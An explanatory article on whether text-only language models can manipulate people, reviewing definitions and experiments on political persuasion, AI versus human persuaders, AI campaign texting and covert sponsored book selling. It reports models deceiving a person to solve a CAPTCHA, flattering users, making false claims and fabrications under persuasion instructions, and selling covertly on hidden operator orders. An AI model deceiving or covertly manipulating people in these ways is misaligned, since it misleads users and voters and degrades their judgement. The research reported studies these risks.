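# Can text-only language models manipulate people, and how far does the harm go?

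## Text-only models, manipulation and the harms people fear from them

A text-only language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. It has no voice, face or body, and by itself it cannot move money or open a door. It can still change what people believe, buy and do, since people already do much of their arguing, selling and swindling in writing. In 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, publicly warned that such a program could be used for spam and propaganda. People now also worry about chatbots that flatter or pressure their users, fraudsters who have a model talk to their victims, and models that help with weapons or break into computers.

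### How developers make a chatbot

Training a language model begins with having it guess the next word in a large body of text. GPT-2, an early model described in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It has 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts to improve the guesses. To produce a passage, a model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and guesses again. Some of the text it learns from was written to persuade. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, points out that a model can pick up rhetoric and emotional appeals from such text without anyone having planned this.

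At this stage the model continues text and often fails to answer a plain question, so developers train it further on human ratings. People score or compare several replies to the same request, and training changes the model's parameters to make the kind of reply they preferred more likely. Usually a second model learns to predict the scores and provides them during training, because people could never read enough replies themselves. This method rewards replies that people like, and people also like flattery. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by Google DeepMind staff, lists this training among the causes of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

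The system prompt comes last. It contains instructions written by the operator, the company that offers the chatbot. The model receives them before the user's first message, and the user normally does not see them. With different system prompts, the same model can be a patient tutor on one website and a salesman on another. In experiments on British adults, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*) used a system prompt to instruct ordinary commercial models to get the participant to sign a petition and not to reveal that aim. They did not need to retrain the models.

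### What receives the text

The harm a model's text can do depends on what its reader is able to do. A reader with nothing to sign or spend may come away with only a changed opinion, at least for the moment. If the reader can pay an invoice or reset a password, the same few sentences can make an employer lose its savings. Sometimes the only power the reader needs is that of being human. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a case, documented by OpenAI, in which a model led a person to think it was a visually impaired human so that the person would solve a CAPTCHA (the puzzle websites use to keep programs out) for it.

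The receiver can also be an ordinary computer program. The program checks the model's output for text in an agreed format, such as a line of code or a purchase order, carries out the instruction, and adds the result to the model's input. Engineers call a model connected this way an agent. The model still only produces text, but that text can take effect without anyone reading or believing it.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

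Suppose a student asks a shop's chatbot whether to buy a £600 laptop or a £900 one, and the system prompt instructs the model to sell the more expensive one.

The chatbot might reply that the student's video-editing course requires 16 gigabytes of memory and that the cheaper machine has 8. If this is true, it is fair persuasion, which El-Sayed and colleagues call rational persuasion because it relies on relevant facts and sound reasons that the student can check. If the chatbot instead falsely says that the manufacturer has recalled the cheaper machine, that is deception. The chatbot can also manipulate the student without saying anything false. For example, if the student has mentioned failing a course last year, it may keep returning to the fear of failing again, although either laptop would do. It would be coercion to tell the student that the shop will keep the refund it owes them on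 an earlier order unless they buy the £900 machine.

El-Sayed and colleagues use influence as the broadest category, which includes coercion and persuasion. Unlike the target of coercion, the target of persuasion can resist, at least in theory. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, and they treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Some philosophers use "persuasion" only for the rational kind, but the wider usage has become common in AI research. It suits experiments, because a model told to change someone's mind will probably use both fair and unfair means. Coercion plays a small part in the effects of text alone, because a chatbot seldom controls anything the user needs.

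The line between fair and unfair is not sharp. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as a case with no clear answer. A chatbot that lists only the £900 laptop's advantages, all of them true, has not lied, but it has hardly helped the student to judge. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, but they keep it because it separates two harms. An outcome harm is the damage that follows from the changed belief or choice, such as wasted money. A process harm is the damage to the person's own decision-making. On their account, manipulation always causes process harm, even when the laptop turns out to be a good buy. Rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still cause outcome harm if the person lacks an important fact.

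### Why a model can manipulate without an intention

Older definitions of manipulation require a manipulator who acts intentionally. El-Sayed and colleagues quote one from the philosopher Daniel Susser and others, who define manipulation as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses. Whether language models have intentions is disputed, so under this definition nobody could determine whether a chatbot had manipulated the student without first settling that question in the philosophy of mind.

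El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative *outputs* instead. An output is manipulative if it (1) reaches users in a way likely to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences, (2) does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and (3) is likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making. These conditions concern the text and its probable effect on a reader. A chatbot that keeps bringing up failure because such messages led to sales during training therefore meets the definition, even if nobody at the shop asked for that and the model has no inner life.

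Jones and Bergen name three causes of such behaviour: examples in the training text, a reward for it during later training, and an instruction in the prompt. On the second cause, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that if a system's reward depends on what people do, and the system can easily influence them, it can often raise its reward by changing the people.

A definition of deception that leaves out intention and covers anything that gives people false beliefs treats a random factual error the same as a lie that appears whenever lying is rewarded. Jones and Bergen separate the two with the term "strategic deception", for a system that gives true answers under some rewards or instructions and false ones under others. An experimenter can test for that by changing the instructions and watching the output. A later DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful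 Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), puts the word "deliberately" back into the definition. However, its measurements don't require judging the model's intention, because they count manipulative cues in the model's messages, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. European law has its own definition, and on the separate question of responsibility, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing intention from the designers, the product, the user or the foreseeable effects.

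Manipulation is not always secret. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, use the guilt trip as an example, since the person often sees what is going on and gives in anyway. It is safer to count influence as manipulation if it exploits a person's weakness or hides its aim, in either case to bypass their judgement.

### How researchers measure influence

To find out whether a text changed anyone's mind, researchers need to know what people would have thought without it. So they randomly assign some people to a control group that doesn't see the text. The effect, in percentage points, is the difference between the two groups' views on a scale from 0 to 100.

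For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021 about claims from real Iranian and Russian propaganda, for instance that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Without reading an article, 24.4% agreed with the claim. After reading one written by GPT-3, 43.5% agreed, an increase of 19.1 percentage points. The original human-written propaganda raised agreement to 47.4%.

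Results from these studies should not be compared directly, because the control groups and units differ. Goldstein and colleagues compared reading an article with reading none. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling. Akbulut and colleagues, who ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, gave their control group one-sided information cards, so their figures measure only what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. They also report odds ratios instead of percentage points. The GPT-3 result above would be an odds ratio of about 2.4.

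Giving an opinion on a questionnaire takes little effort, so some studies also record behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a petition signature only if the participant entered a name and email address on the petition page and submitted them. Conversations with a model raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Across models and prompts, the effect on attitudes was only weakly correlated with the effect on signing (0.05 across 15 conditions and 0.18 across 8), though with so few conditions a moderate correlation could go undetected. Still, the prompt that told models to supply facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst of eight at getting signatures, so a result about opinions is poor evidence about actions. The signing results are also limited, because participants were paid to complete the conversation and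 signing a petition is a small commitment.

These figures don't separate fair influence from unfair influence. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy", and they separately report how often the model used manipulative cues, which they call "propensity". How often the model used these cues did not consistently predict how many people it influenced.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the fear of automated propaganda

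In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to release the full model because it feared people would use it for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticised how OpenAI handled the decision but left open whether withholding the model was right. OpenAI then released larger versions in steps. When it released the largest, nine months after the announcement, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though outside researchers had shown that they could tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

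GPT-3 followed in 2020 and wrote far better. Its developers stated in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that it could augment any socially harmful activity that relies on generating text, since many of these had depended on people who could write well enough. Their examples included spam, phishing and fraudulent essays. In their own test, readers told GPT-3's news articles from human ones 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Chand Rajendra-Nicolucci, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expected automated harassment of journalists and "flooding", the practice of burying unwelcome speech in a mass of other material. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University tested the model on six tasks from real disinformation campaigns and found it best at writing many short variations on a theme. CSET's *Truth, Lies and Automation* also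 describes a survey in which opposition to sanctions on China doubled after people read five GPT-3 messages that humans had selected.

Part of this came true. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia that had been copying articles from partisan outlets almost word for word. In September 2023 the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the earlier period, and in a survey experiment the new articles were as persuasive as the old ones. The researchers acknowledge that something else may have changed at the site in the same weeks.

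### Four kinds of harm

Mass messaging, the harm people feared in those years, is one of four kinds. An operator uses a model to send many messages to many people cheaply. The effect may still be small. Jones and Bergen note that models might not improve on the most persuasive messages humans already write, and that propaganda from opposing sides might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the hard part is getting people to engage at all.

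When a chatbot manipulates an individual, it does so through conversation, unlike a leaflet. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that it can adjust to each reply, that it can move a person over weeks in steps too small to notice, and that nobody reviews most of what it writes. This kind of manipulation includes covert selling, companion apps (chatbots sold as friends or partners) that hold on to their users, flattery that feeds a delusion, and romance fraud. A merchant or a criminal may be behind it, or there may be nobody behind it if training on ratings produced the behaviour.

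A model can help with a dangerous task without manipulating anyone. The user asks for the text, and the victims never see the conversation. As early as 2021, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* listed assistance with code for cyberattacks and weapons alongside disinformation and fraud. Measuring persuasion in percentage points is useless here, so researchers ask about uplift, the extra success a person has at the harmful task because a model helped.

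The remaining kind of harm occurs when the model itself acts as an agent, with a computer carrying out its text and no human choosing the final step. Jones and Bergen distinguish misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, from misalignment, in which the model causes harm that the user did not want. An agent can do harm in either way. It may also need to persuade people to do things a computer cannot, as with the CAPTCHA.

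## Changing political opinions: experiments and the 2026 US campaign

Participants in the GPT-3 propaganda experiment read a finished article. A chatbot can also answer a reader's objections, and researchers have since measured how much this adds to its persuasiveness. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest such test, which covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

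A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by about 9 percentage points, compared with 6.1 points for reading a 200-word message by the same model. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had not found that interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but their study was smaller and could more easily have missed a three-point difference.

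### What made the models more persuasive

In the *Science* experiments, political chatbots gained little persuasive power from larger models or from tailoring their arguments to each voter, two developments that people commonly fear. Persuasion rose by about 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. This trend was clear among models that the researchers had trained to chat in a uniform way, but not among commercial models, which each company trains by its own methods. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size and released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

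The worry about tailoring goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy whose supposed "microtargeting" of voters in 2016 drew wide publicity. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's first rating and the reasons behind it. In other versions, they also used nine personal details, such as age, gender and party, to train the model. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. The study was large enough to show a real but small gain.

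The model's instructions mattered more. Models with a system prompt only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those with a system prompt to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6, the largest shift of the eight strategies. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories. These techniques may work better when people use them than when chatbots do.

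The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a second model that predicted how far each possible reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. For two versions of Llama, a model that anyone can download and modify, this added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. The smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points. A political group with modest resources could therefore build a chatbot about as persuasive as a recent commercial model, without the safeguards that a commercial developer might add.

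Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. An automated checker rated 81% of 466,769 claims accurate, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to supply facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

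The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told the large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, gave a simpler explanation for the false claims in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (Science News, 2025). He said that a chatbot that has to produce a huge number of facts will run out of sound ones and start using worse ones.

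Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of a chatbot that combined the best model, prompt, training and personal data. It would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average condition.

### Contests with human persuaders

A 10-point shift would matter less if any capable person could produce it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) compared models with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and the researchers have since added a follow-up survey. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems and paid for the research.

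In the first three experiments, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals and joined a text chat without being told whether the other party was a person or a program. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes. The control group talked to a model about a non-political topic. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all had the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* experiments, which was to supply information.

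The researchers tried to make the human side as strong as possible. Besides 132 ordinary British survey-takers, they recruited 87 top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The best performers in these selected groups could win up to £1,000.

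| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey-takers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row covers 43 of the debaters, who came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. The coaching raised their effect by about one point, which could be chance. The AI's lead of 4.1 points comes from comparing the coached debaters with the models in the second experiment. Measured in the same way, the lead before coaching was 6.0 points. The best individual human was four points below the AI average.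 Among people who opposed the proposal at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans.

These leads over very good competitors are consistent, but they fall far short of superpersuasion, a supposed ability to persuade much better than the best humans can.

In another condition, the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and message length. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the unrestricted models wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the models had to write about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each message, they no longer had a lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points. Conversations with the slowed models lasted just as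 many turns as before, so shorter conversations don't explain the drop.

The fourth experiment used real money. The canvassing firm AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for Save the Children over seven years, and 18 of its canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 for donations to the same charity. Participants had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. The AI raised both the share of people who gave anything and the amount donors gave.

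In the petition experiments described earlier, giving people facts about the issue had been a poor way to get signatures, so for the donations the researchers had the model explain what a gift would concretely achieve. The result shows that the AI's advantage can extend to behaviour, although giving away part of an unexpected pound is an easy choice.

### Why more information persuades

An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a slowed one made about 12. Participants who talked to slowed models gave ratings about 12 points lower for the strength of the arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number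 of claims, little or no difference between AI and humans remained.

They also found little support for a more psychological explanation. Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points. The models did not use more emphatic language than the humans.

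The explanation still has gaps. The researchers randomly assigned people to fast or slow models, but they did not randomly assign the number of claims, and the restriction changed speed, length and content together. The debaters' results also fit the explanation less well. Coaching raised their number of claims per conversation by about 1.6, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to about 4.6. The slowed AI made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than they were. So the debaters must have persuaded more with each claim, or done something else well that the count doesn't measure.

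The experiment also prevented everyone from copying and pasting, to keep humans from using AI. In a real campaign, a volunteer with a file of prepared paragraphs could send long, dense messages almost as fast as a model. The models' advantage in these contests is therefore partly due to their human opponents having to type every word.

### Whether this is manipulation

*Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* (2025), Science Media Centre Spain's coverage of the *Science* and *Nature* studies, attributed the effect more to the accumulation of fact-based claims than to psychological manipulation. That is a fair description of what the models did, but it doesn't settle the moral question. If a chatbot gives a voter ten true and relevant reasons to support a rent cap, and the voter weighs them, it has used rational persuasion, and adding ten more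 reasons of the same kind doesn't make it manipulation.

But voters may never weigh these claims. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether each claim adds to the persuasion, whether a longer list is more likely to contain the one argument that suits the listener, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. In the last case the chatbot would be exploiting a mental shortcut, which is one mark of manipulation in El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. Long messages that arrive instantly may also leave people less time to think of counterarguments. However, opinions formed without much thought usually fade sooner, and those formed with an AI did not fade faster than those formed with a human, which is some evidence that people do think about the claims.

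The false claims are a clearer problem, because that definition also covers misrepresenting information. Participants could hardly protect themselves against false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up, and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A chatbot built for maximum persuasion, with almost a third of its claims inaccurate, would therefore often mislead voters, even if nobody had told it to lie and true claims would have persuaded just as well.

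A chatbot can change people's political opinions without hiding its purpose. Participants in the *Nature* study of voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their views, according to Nature Asia (2025). In everyday use the aim could be hidden, as when a shopping assistant favours a sponsor's products without saying so. Jacob Teeny, who studies persuasion at Northwestern University, gave Science News the political example of a chatbot that is asked about dinner and mentions that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Mentioning this would be manipulation even if it were true.

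### Candidates are harder to move than issues

Most people have thought little about any particular policy proposal, so their ratings can move easily, but their views of a well-known presidential candidate are firmer. For the *Nature* study, Rand's group recruited more than 2,300 Americans in late summer 2024 and had them talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Science News reports that Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points towards him on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris one moved about 2.3 points towards her. A chatbot that supported the candidate a person already preferred had little effect. Few people changed how they planned to vote. Lisa Argyle, who wrote a commentary on the studies, said that the chatbot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate,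 but not how they see their own.

Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the same experiment moved people by roughly 10 points towards the candidate they liked less. In Massachusetts, a version about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also had double-digit effects. Voters in the American presidential race may have had less left to learn about the candidates.

In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although all had instructions to stick to the facts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) suggests that the models' knowledge of the two sides' material is uneven. If so, rival campaigns using the same model with equal care would still mislead voters to different degrees.

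Vargiu and Nai compare the American result of 2–3 points with political advertising, which on a realistic estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Taken literally, the comparison favours chatbots too much, because moving from 10 to 13 on a scale of support is not the same as changing one's vote, and an advertisement can reach millions of people who would never talk politics with a chatbot.

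### The case for small effects in practice

In 2023, well before these experiments, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. Mercier has long held that people are much harder to fool than most people think. The experiments count against the strongest form of that view, since people did change their minds, often persuaded by false claims. They are much weaker evidence about what happens outside an experiment.

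Researchers paid people to take part in these studies, at about £12 an hour in the contests with humans. Participants had volunteered for a conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues excluded those who didn't engage with the task. The average therefore describes people who read the messages. A voter at home can ignore a chatbot, close it, or hear from the other side an hour later. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck, because long conversations full of information persuade best but few people may want them. Participants did stay well beyond the two exchanges required for their fee, but that shows only that people who have begun such a conversation don't mind continuing it.

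Ratings before and after a chat can also hide resistance. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The people most invested in a theory often pushed back, and some dismissed the chatbot as naive. One said it interpreted "everything as sunshine and rainbows". Wardle, Brown and Scales accept randomised trials but want researchers also to examine what people think a chatbot is and whose interests they think it serves, because these beliefs affect whether people listen at all.

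*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found in an experiment that ChatGPT was less persuasive in arguing for the consensus view of economists when people saw it as politically biased. This probably matters a good deal in politics. A campaign's chatbot is openly on one side, so it may be less persuasive than results from a seemingly neutral model suggest. However, simply labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive.

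The effects also fade. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the original shift remained one month after a conversation with GPT-4o. In the *Nature* study, about a third remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone from their contests again. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals. The effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

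The effect shrank by 85%, which is too much to call it a conversion. But what remained came from a single conversation, and after so long it is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Fading matters less to a campaign if the conversation takes place in the last week before the vote.

The remaining objection is that chatbots may not reach many voters. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, build on the political scientist John Zaller's point that voters must receive a message before they can accept it. The experiments ensure that participants receive the message and measure only whether they accept it. Using simulations that include the cost of reaching people, Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot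 would cost $48–$74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. They still conclude that chatbots are probably not a substantial threat to democracy at present, because it is hard to get large numbers of people to talk to one. Across digital media, the number of people who see a message also varies far more than its power to persuade those who do.

### What AI texting could do in the 2026 midterms

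In 2026, some American campaigns let language models text voters. A person usually writes and sends the first message, and the model takes over if the voter replies, as the Republican strategist Eric Wilson explained in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). The model works from campaign-approved material, records what voters care about, and sometimes tries to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used the technology but told Kathryn Watson for CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI".

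Vector Political, a firm that specialises in this kind of texting, had sent about 2.5 million messages and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations by July. By 30 October it had sent more than 3 million messages and held more than 35,000 conversations, about 12 per 1,000 texts. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, told KERA News that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. If every message went to a different person, 3 million texts would lead to between 15,000 and 60,000 of these longer exchanges, which is consistent with the number of conversations the firm reports. The counts and rates all come from the firm itself, which sells the service.

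An estimate of the votes gained from the 35,000 conversations assumes that each was with a different person who was going to vote and preferred the other candidate. It also assumes that texting works as well as the six-minute chats in the *Nature* study, and that moving 100 people by one point of support gains one vote. The American effects of 2.3 to 4 points would then gain about 800 to 1,400 votes, and the 10-point effects from Canada and Poland would gain 3,500. If the conversations took place a month before the election and a third of the American effect lasted until election day, the gain would be about 270 to 470 votes.

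Even the middle of that range is probably too high. Some people who replied must already have supported the candidate, and the chatbots in the experiment had little effect on supporters. Few participants changed their voting plans, so a one-point gain in support probably produces less than one vote per 100 people. The firm's conversations were also spread over different races. A single campaign that texted 300,000 people could expect about 3,500 conversations and, on the same assumptions, 80 to 140 votes. If all those voters switched from the rival, the gap between the candidates would change by 160 to 280 votes, which could decide an extremely close race but very few others.

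The cost would be ordinary for a campaign. KPBS's *The new robocall* (2024) put the cost of a political text at a few cents. At 3 to 5 cents each, 3 million texts cost $90,000 to $150,000, or about $64 to $186 for each of the 800 to 1,400 votes, excluding the cost of the AI. This rough estimate is close to those by Chen and colleagues, though most of the range is above their figure for chatbots. If only a third of the effect lasts until election day, the cost per vote triples.

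AI texting was still small in 2026. Washingtonian's *Why Are Annoying Political Texts Out of Control?* (2024) quotes an estimate that Americans received 15 billion political texts in the midterm year of 2022, about 50 per phone. Vector Political's total is one five-thousandth of that. If campaigns used AI to text each of the roughly 300 million phones once and got the same response, they would have 3.5 million conversations and move perhaps 80,000 to 140,000 votes nationwide, some towards each party. But the response would probably fall as more campaigns used AI texting, since people who already receive 50 political texts a year have little reason to welcome more. Some people in the industry told KERA News that texting is a limited and annoying tool and that AI won't improve it.

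The laboratory results also suggest that a texting model has little advantage over a good volunteer in any single conversation. Tom Carroll, whose company Convos sells a similar service, tells campaigns to have their bots send one sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. Such texts are close to the short messages with which the slowed AI only matched coached, world-class debaters, though that is still impressive. A campaign gains more from the model's ability to hold thousands of conversations a day, in any language, and answer each voter within 30 seconds. The personal data it collects may help a campaign decide what to talk about, but the *Science* results suggest that using them to tailor arguments would add less than a point.

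CBS News published the firm's totals four days before the election, but a count of conversations is not enough to tell how the same people would have voted without them. A campaign could test this by randomly dividing voters into two groups after they reply to a text. The model would discuss the candidate with one half and only thank the other, and a polling firm would later ask both groups about their vote. With 35,000 people, this test could detect a shift of three points if enough of them answered. Texting a random half of a list would be far less practical. Only 12 conversations result from every 1,000 texts, so the expected difference in votes between the two halves is about 0.03 percentage points, and detecting it would take tens of millions of people in each half.

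The argument from limited reach is weaker when people start the conversation themselves. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics. Nobody has to pay to reach them or get their attention. Chen and colleagues expect the risk to grow as this use grows. The companies that run these chatbots, unlike outside campaigns, can give them instructions, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

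## Selling products: the e-book experiment and advertising in ChatGPT

Most people care less about which novel they read next than about who governs them, so a shopper's choice should be easier to change than a voter's. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how far a chatbot could change shoppers' choices. Earlier experiments had mostly offered people two options, but Salvi and colleagues built an online bookshop with 5,495 Kindle titles, priced between $2.99 and $10. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one to receive after the study.

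The software showed shoppers a set of books and randomly marked a fifth of them as sponsored, so on average the sponsored books were no better or worse than the others. Without any promotion, shoppers would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

### Five ways to promote a book

Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others described what they wanted to a chatbot, which searched the catalogue and recommended books five at a time. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

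| Condition | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the truth came out (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | At the top of each results page, without a label | 22.4% | 2.9% | -1.2 |
| Chat, placement | First in the row of recommendations, with a neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% | -3.2 |
| Chat, persuasion | The model had instructions to persuade shoppers to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% | about -5 |
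| Chat, labelled persuasion | Same instructions, plus a warning to shoppers and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | -5.0 |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | The model had instructions to persuade without shoppers noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% | about -5 |

The two placement conditions, search page and chatbot, differed by only 4.4 points, which could be chance. Instructing the models to sell added another 34.4 points, with the same shop, catalogue and models. Choice rates did not differ significantly between the five models, but with only about 80 shoppers per model in each condition, the study could easily have missed a difference of 15 points.

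Participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. Their detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. In the persuasion condition, only 22.3% noticed any bias, but about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

Concealing the persuasion roughly halved its effect. Open persuasion gained 41 percentage points over the 20% expected by chance, while concealed persuasion gained 21. The share of shoppers who noticed any bias fell only from 22.3% to 14.6%. A shop that cared only about immediate sales would have little reason to tell its model to hide the persuasion, since most customers don't notice it even when it is open.

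The headline comparison, in which persuasion had nearly three times the success rate of search placement, makes the chatbot look somewhat stronger than it is. The search page was a weak baseline because it promoted random books and gave no reasons to buy them, whereas real advertisers target their audience and write copy for their products. Salvi and colleagues also didn't test a fixed, model-written sales pitch for each book, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of one-sided descriptions.

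### How the models sold the books

Two researchers read samples of the conversations and listed 11 strategies the models had used, six for praising a book and five for disparaging one. Three newer models then checked all 1,207 conversations from the persuasion conditions for these strategies. A strategy counted as present only if all three models agreed, and their judgements closely matched the researchers'. The table gives the strategies with the clearest figures, for the condition with open persuasion and no labels.

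| Strategy | What the model does | Which books received it more often |
|---|---|---|
| Positive amplification | Uses superlatives and emotional language | Sponsored, by 96 points |
| Personalisation | Connects the book to the shopper's stated tastes | Sponsored, by 65 points |
| Embellishment | Presents unverifiable praise as fact | Sponsored, by 43 points |
| Social proof | Cites the book's popularity as a reason to read it | Sponsored, by 33 points |
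| Hard fabrication | Makes a false claim, such as an invented award | Sponsored, by 3 points |
| Active hedging | Adds caveats or warnings | Unsponsored, by 55 points |
| Understated description | Gives a flat summary with no reason to be interested | Unsponsored, by 42 points |

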